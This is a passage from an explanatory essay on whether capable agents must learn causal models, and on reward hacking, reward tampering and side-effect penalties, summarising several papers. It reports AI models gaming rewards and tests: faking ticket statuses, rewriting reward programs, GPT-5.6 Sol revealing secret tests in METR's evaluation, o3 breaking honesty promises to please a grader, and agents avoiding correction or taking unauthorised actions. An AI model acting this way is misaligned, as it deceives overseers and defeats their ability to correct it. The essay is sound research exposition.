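A support agent usually makes more than one guess. Richens, Abel and colleagues study an agent that moves through a fully visible environment with fixed rules and pursues sequences of goals, such as reaching one state and then taking a certain action in another. The depth n is the number of goals in the sequence, and δ limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible agent. An agent with δ = 0.1 succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent.

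The switching point reappears as a bet on a count. Suppose the agent must try a sticky door n times, and its first move commits it either to the door opening at most k times or to the door opening more than k times. A competent agent bets on "more" when k is small and on "at most" when k is large. The value of k at which it changes its bet reveals how often the door opens. From bets of this type, Richens and colleagues recover the probability P of each transition (that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state) with an error of at most:

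√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an action that works 80% of the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.19 at depth 11 and 0.06 at depth 101. For an agent with δ = 0.9, which is only guaranteed to succeed a tenth as often as the best possible agent, the bound is also 0.06 at depth 901. So even an unreliable agent must have an accurate model if it maintains that relative success rate on long enough tasks.

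The guarantee is weak for rare events. If an action goes wrong once in a thousand times, the error bound at depth 101 is about 0.005, or about five times the probability. An agent could satisfy the theorem and still be badly wrong about how likely a rare accident is, which is often what a safety engineer most wants to know.

At depth 1 the bound becomes useless, and Richens and colleagues show that a better proof wouldn't help. They construct an agent that is optimal for every goal it must reach immediately after its first action, whatever the transition probabilities are, so its behaviour gives no information about them. An agent that optimises only the next step needs to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to work.

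This seems to conflict with the guessing agent, which also acted once but revealed a probability. I think it did so because we forced X to 0 with a stated probability, which made the agent compare an unknown chance with a known one at many values of the known one. In the door example, k has the same role. An agent that never faces such comparisons needs only a ranking of its actions.

Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents that violate the theorem's assumptions. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on records of random behaviour in it. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the error fell roughly as 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

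This method recovers less than a full causal graph. It predicts the next state from the current state and the action, but if two parts of the state change in the same step, it doesn't show which affects the other. Handling new goals in a familiar environment therefore requires strictly less causal knowledge than handling a changed environment.

### Random choices and hidden facts

Both theorems fit language-model agents poorly, because these agents usually pick their words at random and see only a small part of the systems they work on. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) allows random policies and hidden states, and requires only low average regret over a chosen set of tests.

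In each test, the agent bets on what will happen after a given series of actions. If an event has a 90% chance, betting on it succeeds 90% of the time and betting against it succeeds only 10% of the time. An agent whose success rate is 5% below the best attainable rate can therefore bet against such an event only about 6% of the time. If the event has a 55% chance, the same loss allows the agent to bet against it 27% of the time. A competent agent must therefore be right about which outcome is more likely in most clear cases, but it can be wrong more often when the chances are nearly even.

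With hidden states, yes-or-no bets aren't enough to recover the probabilities. Nayebi constructs two environments that have different probabilities but in which the same bets are always best. A graded comparison again solves the problem, this time between the event and a lottery with stated odds. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of δ, the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most 2δ + 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries, the typical error is therefore at most 0.05 for a perfect agent and at most 0.15 for an agent with an average regret of 0.01.

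The agent also needs a memory. Suppose two customers send the same last message but, given their histories, the agent should bet confidently on opposite outcomes. An agent whose memory is the same in both cases must do badly with at least one customer.

These results do not extend to counterfactuals. Nayebi proves that even knowing exactly what every action does is not enough to determine what a different action would have done in the same case. The two noise models for the hard support ticket were an example of this. So an agent can be as competent as these theorems require and still lack the knowledge needed to answer questions about blame.

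### When the action changes the environment

Richens and Everitt left out tasks in which the agent's decision affects the things its utility depends on, which excludes nearly everything an agent does with tools. They expected their result to extend to such tasks, and Ceriscioli and Mohan proved this in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025).

*Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), a workshop version of their work, contains an example with known answers. The agent's decision affects B, B may affect A, and the agent earns 1 if its decision matches A. With B held at 0, the agent chooses 0. We then force A to 1 in a growing share of cases, and the agent switches to 1 when that share reaches 2/7. At that point A is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Since A is unforced in the other 5/7 of cases,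 and 5/7 × 0.7 = 0.5, an unforced A must be 0 with probability 0.7 when B is held at 0. That probability is 0.1 when B is held at 1, so B affects A.

The algorithm requires as input, though, which variables the decision directly affects and how it affects them. In another of the paper's examples, an agent knows the month and controls a sprinkler. It gains utility when the grass is wet and loses some for using water. The algorithm is given how rain and the sprinkler wet the grass, and it recovers how common each month is and how likely rain is in that month. This limits its use for auditing an agent, because the effects of the agent's own actions are usually the main thing in doubt.

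### What a deployed agent satisfies

| Result | Where the agent must do well | Other main assumptions | Does a deployed language-model agent qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and Everitt | One decision, under every mixture of local interventions | The decision doesn't change the environment; the utility function is known | No, because its actions change the environment |
| Ceriscioli and Mohan | One decision, which may change the environment, under every mixture of local interventions | The agent is optimal; the decision's direct effects are known | No, because it isn't optimal |
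| Richens and colleagues | Sequences of up to n goals | Everything is visible; the rules never change; every state is reachable; the policy isn't random | No, because it sees little of the state and usually acts at random |
| Nayebi | Bets from a chosen set, on average | Enough of the bets have a clear answer | Possibly, for the bets that someone has tested |

A deployed agent probably meets the condition that no single policy is best everywhere, since a way of handling tickets that suits one company may not suit another. It is furthest from meeting the condition that it be robust to every shift. No company could test its support agent under all mixtures of changes to all relevant variables, and I'd be surprised if any current agent passed. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that is robust to fewer shifts to reveal a less complete causal model, which seems the most sensible way to apply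 the theorem to real systems.

These results also concern agents that must act well without practice after a change. An agent that may experiment has a much easier task, because it can learn the new effects from its own actions. For example, a support agent could try two replies on a hundred customers each. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already received some treatment. The doctor can't make random decisions to see what happens, and so must already know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms.

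### Containing a model and using one

A printed table could list, for every q, whether to guess that X is 1. An agent that follows the table has no regret, and we can work out from its guesses that P(X = 1) is 0.8. But the table contains no probabilities, and following it involves no reasoning about causes. Richens and colleagues accept this point. Their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent plans with it, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

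I don't think this makes the theorems empty, because they still limit where the table can come from. If two causal models fit the training data but call for different guesses under some shift, the data can't determine which guess belongs in the table. Whoever or whatever compiled the table needed further information to choose between them.

Evidence that a network uses a model has to come from inside the network. Richens and Everitt cite a 2022 experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a small language model to predict legal moves in Othello. The network's activations held a representation of the board. When the researchers altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even for positions unlike any in the training data. This is good evidence that the network used its model of the board, but Othello has simple, fixed rules.

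### Predicting the agent in a new setting

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows how little we can predict about an agent's behaviour in new settings from observing it in only one. The result assumes that the agent maximises its expected utility according to some internal model, and that this model is right about the effects of its decisions in the setting where we observe it.

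One example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. In the data, 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure. All of them do well on treatment 1, and half do well on treatment 0. Of the remaining 60%, a third do well on either treatment. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that gives everyone healthy blood pressure.

We can't tell which treatment the AI will choose. The data don't show how the 60% would fare with healthy blood pressure, because something unobserved, such as general fitness, may affect both their blood pressure and their recovery. Treatment 1 could work for anywhere between 40% and 100% of the new patients, and treatment 0 for anywhere between 20% and 80%. Bellot and colleagues give two models that fit the data equally well, so the AI could have learned either. In one, treatment 1 works for 80% of the new patients and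 treatment 0 for 20%, while in the other, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%.

Sometimes the ranges don't overlap. If 90% of the patients had healthy blood pressure from the start, with the same success rates among them, treatment 1 would work for at least 90% of the new patients and treatment 0 for at most 55%, so we could be sure that the AI would avoid treatment 0. In this example, we can make that prediction whenever the healthy share is above two thirds. Watching the AI in several settings also narrows the ranges. But if the AI knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not what, we can't rule out any choice.

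This is compatible with Richens and Everitt's theorem, which relies on the agent's behaviour under every shift. Like the hospital, an evaluator who has seen an agent in only one test environment can usually rule out little about how it will behave in deployment, even if the agent is competent and its goal is known.

### Is prediction at scale enough?

Many researchers think that agents can do without causal models. In his 1991 paper "Intelligence without representation", the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that an agent which keeps sensing and acting doesn't need another one. Systems trained without an explicit model have since learned a wide range of tasks. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, is very accurate, yet a 2022 study found that it hadn't improved our understanding of how proteins fold.

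The strongest form of the argument against needing a causal model is that neural networks can exploit many other regularities. If a large network trained on enough varied data finds a non-causal regularity that holds in new settings, it can act well there without having learned what causes what. Earlier proofs that adaptation requires causal knowledge supposed that the learner made assumptions only about causal structure, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

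The 2024 theorem applies however the agent learned and whatever is inside it. If prediction at scale produces an agent that does well under all the shifts the theorem covers, it has also produced a causal model, whether or not anyone intended it to. But the theorem doesn't show that an agent needs such broad robustness to be useful, and the sceptics are right about systems that work in stable conditions. AlphaFold works on a problem whose physics stays the same, and plenty of profitable software runs in conditions that rarely change.

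Passive observations alone, however many, don't determine what interventions do. But the text that language models learn from also includes reports of clinical trials, bug fixes with the results before and after, and plain statements that one thing causes another. A model could therefore learn a lot about the effects of other people's interventions by passively predicting this text.

Benchmark scores are poor evidence on whether an agent has learned a causal model. By 2023 language models had the best results on several tests of causal reasoning, and Richens and Everitt describe a dispute over whether the models reasoned about causes or repeated causal statements from their training text. A fairer test would use an invented system that no text describes. The agent would first experiment on the system, then bet on outcomes as researchers announced changes to it. The points at which it switched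 bets would show what it had learned. Some agents should choose their own experiments while others receive results that the researchers picked, because an agent can fail either by running uninformative experiments or by misreading good ones.

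## What makes reward a causal notion?

The guessing agent received a reward of 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one, and we assumed the reward was always correct. In real tasks, a program, a trained model or a person has to produce the reward, and it can go up even when nothing has improved.

Suppose the company trains its support agent with a reward of 1 for every solved ticket. This plan relies on three causal relations. The agent's actions must affect the reward, the reward should depend on whether the customer's problem is solved, and the reward must change the agent's policy. Most trouble arises when the first and third relations hold but the reward no longer depends on whether customers get help.

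### How a reward changes a policy

Many training methods for language models follow the policy gradient, which *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) writes as:

∇J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Here J is the expected reward, x is a prompt, y is the model's response, r is the reward, and π(y | x) is the probability of that response under the model's current parameters θ. The last factor is the direction to move the parameters to make y more likely, and the reward determines how strongly to move them that way.

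Take the hard tickets, of which the agent escalates 80%, and let a single parameter, the log-odds of escalating, control that share. The average push on this parameter is:

0.8 × 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.032

The term in brackets is the difference in average reward between escalating a hard ticket and keeping it. Because the agent samples its own action, this difference is the causal effect of escalating on reward. Training therefore adjusts the policy according to that effect, even if the reward doesn't measure anything meaningful.

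Random rewards separate these relations. *Probe with Participation Trophies* describes training that follows the usual procedure, except that the reward no longer indicates whether a response is correct. If a coin toss sets the reward for each ticket, the bracket is zero and so is the average update. But each individual update after a lucky toss still makes the agent more likely to repeat what it did. The reward still changes the policy, even though neither the agent's actions nor the customer's problem influences the reward.

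### Hacking and tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers want done, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives. Reward hacking raises the observed reward through a causal path that doesn't go through the intended outcome.

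Suppose a program gives an agent a reward of 1 for each support ticket whose status is "solved", and the agent can set that status. An honest agent solves 60% of its tickets and marks only those as solved. Another agent sends every customer a stock reply, which solves 20% of its tickets, and marks them all as solved. The second agent averages a reward of 1 per ticket, compared with 0.6 for the first, although it helps only a third as many customers.

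*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimising an imperfect proxy for the true reward leads to poor results on the true reward. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising the proxy's expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. The ticket status clearly fails that test. The definition compares expected values and doesn't mention causes. A causal graph also shows how the agent's reward rose, which here was along a path from the action to the status to the reward that didn't pass through the customer's problem.

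An agent tampers with its reward when it interferes with the process that produces the reward. It could rewrite the reward program so that it always returns 1, or it could delete complaints before the program reads them. Everitt and Hutter call the first reward-function tampering and the second input tampering. They give a real example from 1954, when researchers put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains. The rats pressed the button that delivered the current and forgot to eat and sleep.

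The boundary between hacking and tampering depends on what the designers count as part of the reward process. If they regard the status field as a sensor that should be accurate, a false entry is input tampering. If they just chose to reward closed tickets, the agent has exploited a bad choice and left the process intact.

Bad choices of this kind often start with a sensible belief. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions tend to mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will lead to it. For example, a manager who rewards fast replies probably thinks that speed helps to solve problems, but ends up rewarding fast replies even when they don't solve the problem.

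Ward, Everitt and colleagues contrast reward hacking with misgeneralisation, in which the feedback may be correct but the system extrapolates it in an unintended way. For example, the maze agent that followed the floor instead of the pill had received the right reward in every training maze, so improving the reward in those mazes would not have helped.

### Which variables are worth controlling?

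A causal influence diagram can show where such bypasses might exist before anyone trains an agent. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues give two criteria for this. The first is value of control. A variable X has it if the agent could do better by choosing the rule that sets X:

max over π of E[U] < max over π and g of E[U with rule g for X]

The new rule g may use only the inputs X already has. A diagram allows X to have value of control exactly when a directed path from X to the utility remains after we remove the information links that can't help the agent decide.

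In the ticket queue, difficulty has value of control. With a penalty of 0.1 per escalation, the best policy earned an average of 0.65 per ticket. If the agent could make every ticket easy, it would keep them all and earn 0.90. But it can't, so this value gives it no reason to act differently.

The second criterion, an instrumental control incentive, takes the agent's limits into account. It uses a nested counterfactual, U with X as under d, which is the utility if the agent's decision stays as it is but X takes the value it would have had under another decision d. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for some set of observations, every optimal policy gives

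E[U with X as under d | observations] ≠ E[U | observations]

A diagram allows this exactly when it contains a directed path from the decision through X to the utility. Difficulty isn't on such a path, because no arrow leads to it from the decision to escalate.

In the content recommender, posts affect clicks both directly and through the user's later opinions. The full diagram also includes the user's original opinions, which shape the later ones and inform a model the system uses to pick posts. Every variable except the decision has value of control, including the original opinions, which the system can't change. Only the later opinions and the clicks lie on a path from the decision to the utility.

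An example with invented numbers illustrates the incentive. A political post agitates the user before they decide whether to click, while an apolitical post leaves them calm.

| Post | Chance of a click from a calm user | Chance of a click from an agitated user |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Apolitical | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The political post gets 0.6 expected clicks and the apolitical one gets 0.3, so the best policy is to show the political post. If the user saw the political post but held the opinions that the apolitical post would have left, expected clicks would fall to 0.2. Most of the political post's success therefore comes from changing the user's opinions, and without that change the user would prefer the apolitical post.

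To remove the incentive, Everitt and colleagues reward the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences, instead of for actual clicks. The prediction is 0.2 for the political post and 0.3 for the apolitical one, so the system shows the apolitical post. No causal path now runs from the decision through the user's later opinions to the utility. The system still has an incentive to raise the predicted clicks, so it still picks posts that people want.

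The result depends on how the predictor is trained. If it learns from the records of users who have already read weeks of political posts, it will predict 0.6 for the next one, and that prediction will include the effect of the manipulation. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the predictor to estimate how many clicks each post would get if the system offered that post alone.

The criterion also leaves out side effects. Under the new objective, a user who really likes political posts will still get them and may still become agitated. The objective gives the system no incentive to cause or avoid this, so designers who are concerned about it need to decide which causal paths an objective should count.

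A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't establish that one exists. An arrow from opinions to clicks means only that opinions may affect clicks, and in a particular population they might not.

### Removing the incentive to tamper

The same path criterion applies to tampering. Everitt and Hutter's group built a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds. One tile holds the reward for a rock and another holds the reward for a diamond. Each reward is either −1 or +1, and stepping on a tile flips its value. The initial settings wrongly reward rocks, but the user corrects them if the agent passes by.

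One path runs from the agent's action to the position of the diamonds and on to the reward. Another runs from the action to the tiles and on to the reward, and the user gains nothing from that one. How the best policy uses the second path depends on what exactly the agent maximises:

| What the agent maximises | What it does |
|---|---|
| Reward under whatever settings the tiles have at the time | Sets both tiles to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
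| Reward under the current settings, allowing for the way new settings would change its later actions | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| Reward under the current settings, as if it would go on following them | Doesn't avoid the user, and gathers diamonds once corrected |
| The reward that the user intends, which it infers from the user's corrections | Goes to the user at once, then gathers diamonds |
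| Reward under the settings that would have resulted from a fixed, harmless policy | Works out that the user would have chosen diamonds, and gathers them |

The agent in the second row judges the future by its present reward function, so it has no incentive to rig the tiles, but it does have one to prevent a mistake from being corrected. The agent in the third row lacks that incentive because it plans as if its later actions were already settled.

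The main attraction of this approach is that these results hold however capable the agent is, but they depend on assumptions that can fail. One is that the reward function affects nothing except the agent. If other agents can read the reward function, the agent may want to change it to show that it will cooperate. An agent that learns what the user intends also has an incentive to get more information, and in the worst case it could interrogate the user by force.

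### Is utility something the world causes?

These diagrams draw utility as a node with arrows running into it, as if the world caused it. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) object to this in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. Suppose one agent wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another wants as few as possible. If each agent's utility has its own node, the value of either node determines the value of the other, although neither causes the other. The connection is logical, so it makes no sense to intervene on one node while keeping the rule that determines the other unchanged.

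Utility is therefore defined as a function of the model's variables. The number of bicycles is one of these variables, and the two agents rank its values in opposite ways. This changes the incentive criteria little, since a path to the utility node becomes a path to one of the variables that utility depends on.

When reward means a training signal, though, a node seems right. An engineer can set the stored number to 1 without touching the ticket, and the agent might do the same. That is an ordinary intervention, and tampering requires it. The value the managers place on a solved ticket isn't stored anywhere an agent could overwrite, so a function describes it better. The two are easy to confuse because designers hope the signal will match the value.

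### Rewards learned from people's choices

No one knows how to write a program that scores a helpful reply, so developers often train a reward model on human choices. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, give the usual formula, in which w is the preferred response and l the other:

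P(w preferred to l) = exp(r(w)) / (exp(r(w)) + exp(r(l)))

A one-point lead means a 73% chance of being preferred. Developers then train the language model to score well, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

A reward model is trained on which responses people chose, not on their reasons. If good responses also tend to be long, length predicts the choice, so the model rewards it. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates this with a hidden variable, user engagement, that raises both quality and length, while length itself has no effect on the ratings. The reward model is given the exact length but only a noisy measure of quality. Ordinary regression gives length a weight of about 0.53, because length carries information about quality that the noisy measure misses. An agent could then gain about 0.53 points per unit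 of padding. If the analysis first removes the part of the ratings and of the quality measure that length predicts, the weight on length is about zero.

That is the right answer in a simulation where the true effect is set to zero. With real people, the effect of length is unknown and probably varies. A step-by-step answer to a hard question is longer partly because it is better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports a 2025 test of two methods that weaken the link between length and reward. Both lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where people favour the longer response.

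The main concern in the paper is that several features accompany quality, so if developers suppress one, training pushes the model towards the others. A support agent that can no longer get more reward by writing long replies might get it by agreeing with the customer. The evidence on approval is worrying. Earlier work found that RLHF taught models to defend wrong answers with invented or selective evidence, and that human approval rose while correctness barely changed.

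Yang and colleagues try to avoid naming the misleading features in advance. Their method, CausalRM, splits the reward model's internal representation of a response into two parts and computes the score from only one. A second predictor learns to predict people's preferences from the other part, and training changes the representation to make those predictions fail.

| Measure | Standard reward model | CausalRM |
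|---|---|---|
| Agreement with preferences, dialogue | 70.6% | 72.3% |
| The same, on unfamiliar dialogue data | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| Correct answers after RLHF, mathematics | 67.8% | 74.0% |
| The same, on unfamiliar mathematics data | 83.1% | 89.6% |

Against the best rival method, the gains in mathematics shrink to 1.5 and 1.1 percentage points.

The most convincing test was an intervention. The researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80% of the preferred responses in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, they added it to both kinds equally often. The standard model's accuracy on dialogue fell by 11.4 points, and CausalRM's fell by 1.7. The test for length is weaker. CausalRM's average score hardly varied between short and long solutions, but the researchers didn't lengthen a solution without changing its content, and long solutions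 may differ from short ones in other ways.

It also isn't obvious why the method works. The added phrase did predict people's choices in the training data, so nothing in the training objective clearly keeps it out of the part that feeds the score. "Causal" describes what the researchers hope the split achieves, and the evidence that it does so comes more from the phrase test than from the design.

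### A test score with two causes

An evaluation score can fail in the same way as a reward. In June 2026, METR, which tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The test used more than 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

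GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how one scores those runs:

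| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. At 11.3 hours, the model is about level with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's model from February 2026, and at 270 hours it would be far ahead.

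The tasks are meant to measure how well a model programs, so the score should depend on that ability, but here exploits also affected it. We want to know how often the model would have finished the tasks without cheating, which requires a counterfactual about the runs in which it cheated. Counting those runs as failures assumes that it would have failed all of them, and counting them as successes assumes that it would have finished them all. Apart from sampling error, the true success rate should lie between the two resulting scores.

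Discarding the runs would be neutral only if cheating were unrelated to difficulty, but discarding them left METR without data for several of the most informative long tasks. The analyst who compared escalated and kept tickets without knowing their difficulty made a similar mistake.

A better estimate would need an intervention, such as closing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks. METR relied on other evidence, including further benchmark results from OpenAI, to conclude that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

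### Do agents pursue reward?

So far we have treated "the agent maximises reward" as a modelling assumption. In the policy gradient, the reward only multiplies an update made after the model has acted. The formula doesn't require the model to represent the reward, let alone pursue it. The 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* defends this view for methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model that predicts the environment. Its standard for a "reward optimizer" is demanding: the agent must reliably prefer getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. An agent rewarded for eating pizza meets this standard only if it would rather have the reward than the pizza.

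According to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the essayist Gwern disagrees and holds that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. This is clearest for an agent that plans by predicting the reward of each option and choosing the highest. If such an agent predicts that rewriting the reward program will yield more reward than solving tickets, it will rewrite the program.

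Some of this dispute is about words. The training algorithm pushes the policy towards higher reward, but we can't tell from training scores whether the trained policy picks its actions because it expects them to earn reward. A model whose goal is to help customers and a model whose goal is a good score behave identically as long as helping customers raises the score.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) treat reward-seeking as a causal question, defining it as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's output. To change those beliefs, they train two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the two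 preferences are swapped. They avoid stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model may recognise a test and act accordingly.

Both copies then face a task that they can finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. The models came from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the grader described in the documents rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time when it rewarded honesty. An earlier version did so 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. When the grader rewarded honesty, the late version usually kept its promise even though the leadership described in the documents preferred the finished task.

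On 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average, though not equally in every test. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and leadership, the preference changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

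As a side effect, both sets of documents made the early model break fewer promises than before, probably because they mention honesty so often. Comparing the two copies should cancel most of this shared effect. The method also can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal.

These results count against the broader idea that reward merely builds habits and that models ignore where it comes from. Language models have learned about graders and rewards from text before this training starts, so training can strengthen reasoning about the grader whenever that reasoning increases reward, as apparently happened in the o3 run. The results don't refute the 2022 essay as stated, because a model that breaks a promise in order to finish a task has still finished the task, and the grader's approval isn't the same thing as the stored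 number.

This tendency may be hard to train away. When a model has learned the wrong rule, developers usually add training cases in which the right and wrong rules lead to different behaviour. But a model that predicts what the grader will reward will also get those cases right, so training on them will strengthen the reasoning they were meant to remove.

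## Which effects of an agent's behaviour should be rewarded or penalised?

Suppose the company stops rewarding the agent for the ticket status and instead rewards it for the rating that each customer gives a week later, which the agent can't forge. The agent can still earn a high rating by repairing the fault, by persuading the customer that the broken feature was never worth having, or by repairing the fault and deleting another customer's files along the way. If the reward depends only on the rating, it is the same in all three cases.

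*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often language-model agents finish a job but do something unauthorised on the way. Eleven models each attempted 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, and a program checked the record of each run for completion and for actions the user hadn't authorised. In 15.2% of runs the agent did something unauthorised, such as writing to the wrong object or contacting the wrong person. The rate was 38.8% when the request was ambiguous and averaged 8.4% in the other tasks. Every task contained a trap, so these rates don't describe ordinary work. But models with similar completion rates differed by a factor of up to 4.7 in how often they took unauthorised actions, so a completion score is a poor guide to how often a model will take them.

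Researchers have tried to fix the agent's objective by excluding some causal paths, subtracting a penalty for damage, and rewarding each step for how promising it looks rather than for its later effects.

### Leaving some paths out

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage on purpose. Customers' preferences are a good example, since few people would trust a company to specify what its customers should want. A path-specific objective rewards the agent only for the effects of its action that don't pass through the delicate part.

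Let Z be the delicate variable, a the action under consideration and ā a default action. The score of a is

U(a, with Z as under ā) − U(ā, with Z as under ā)

This is a nested counterfactual, like the one that defined an instrumental control incentive. Here are some invented ratings out of 10:

| Action | Rating if the customer still wants the feature | Rating if the customer no longer wants it |
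|---|---|---|
| Send a stock reply (the default) | 3 | 6 |
| Repair the feature | 7 | 8 |
| Offer a workaround and talk the customer out of the feature | 4 | 9 |

Only the last action changes what the customer wants, so the company would receive ratings of 3 for the stock reply, 7 for the repair and 9 for the persuasion. An agent that maximises ratings therefore talks customers out of the feature. The path-specific objective holds the customer's wants where the stock reply would leave them. The repair then scores 7 − 3 = 4 and the persuasion scores 4 − 3 = 1, so the agent repairs the feature. Of the six points that persuasion adds to the rating, one comes from the workaround and five from the change in what the customer wants.

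The choice of default matters a great deal. If the designers use the company's human staff as the default, and the staff already talk customers out of wanting broken features, the relevant ratings are in the right-hand column, where persuasion gets 9 and the repair gets 8. The agent has no incentive to change what customers want, because the designers score it as if those wants had already changed. But it still chooses persuasion, which scores higher than the repair and changes what customers want as a side effect.

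The method therefore also requires what Farquhar and colleagues call stability, which means that actions not aimed at the delicate variable are unlikely to harm it. They think political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already resist influence from many directions, but they know of no way to prove stability.

Designers can set the default value of Z by simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how Z usually develops, or freezing Z at its present value. The recommender that predicted clicks from a user's original preferences used the last method. Whichever method designers choose, the default value must not depend on the agent's action, or the incentive returns.

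When an agent acts over more than one step, no experiment can measure the objective directly. Today's repair affects both tomorrow's rating and what the customer will want tomorrow. Calculating the objective means using the repair's real quality for its effect on the rating and a default quality for its effect on what the customer wants. Nobody can set one variable to two values in the same case, so designers need a simulator or extra assumptions about the noise to estimate the objective.

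One of the paper's tests is a small game in which an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and collects 10. An agent with a path-specific objective, which holds the person's position fixed, takes the long path, but takes the short path if the person ends up in the river for some other reason. When the researchers made this agent act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path.

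The other test simulates a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users grow more interested in whatever they see, and satisfied users visit more often. The researchers treated preferences, but not loyalty, as delicate, because they considered it fair to win loyalty through good service. All three ways of filling in the default slowed the drift in preferences but didn't stop it. They were about as accurate as ordinary training and took less than 15% more computing time. Even a recommender that picked articles at random shifted preferences somewhat, and an accurate one shifts them faster because it keeps showing people the same topics. The simulation isn't stable in the required sense, so removing the incentive couldn't make the recommender safe.

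### Side effects compared with what?

A path-specific objective is indifferent to what happens to the delicate variable. To make an agent avoid damage, designers can subtract a penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the reward at each step as

r(s, a) − β × d(s₁, s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s₁ is the state after the action, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far apart s₁ and s′ are, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, an agent will walk around a vase to avoid breaking it but will still break eggs for an omelette.

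Using the world's starting state as the baseline for penalties can lead an agent to interfere with events it didn't cause. Suppose a dish in a sushi restaurant is travelling along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the world can't return to its starting state, so the agent avoids the penalty by taking the dish off the belt.

Suppose the baseline is instead the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. But suppose the agent is rewarded for rescuing a vase before it falls off the end of the belt and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. After collecting its reward, the agent puts the vase back on the belt to avoid the penalty for that deviation.

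Krakovna and colleagues prefer to ask what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at this step only, starting from the previous state. The agent is then penalised once for the rescue, and breaking the vase afterwards doesn't cancel the penalty. This baseline has to look ahead, because when an agent places a vase on the belt, the damage only appears later. It also fails when doing nothing is dangerous. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing always leads to a crash, so the agent isn't penalised for spilling coffee in the car, which is no worse than crashing.

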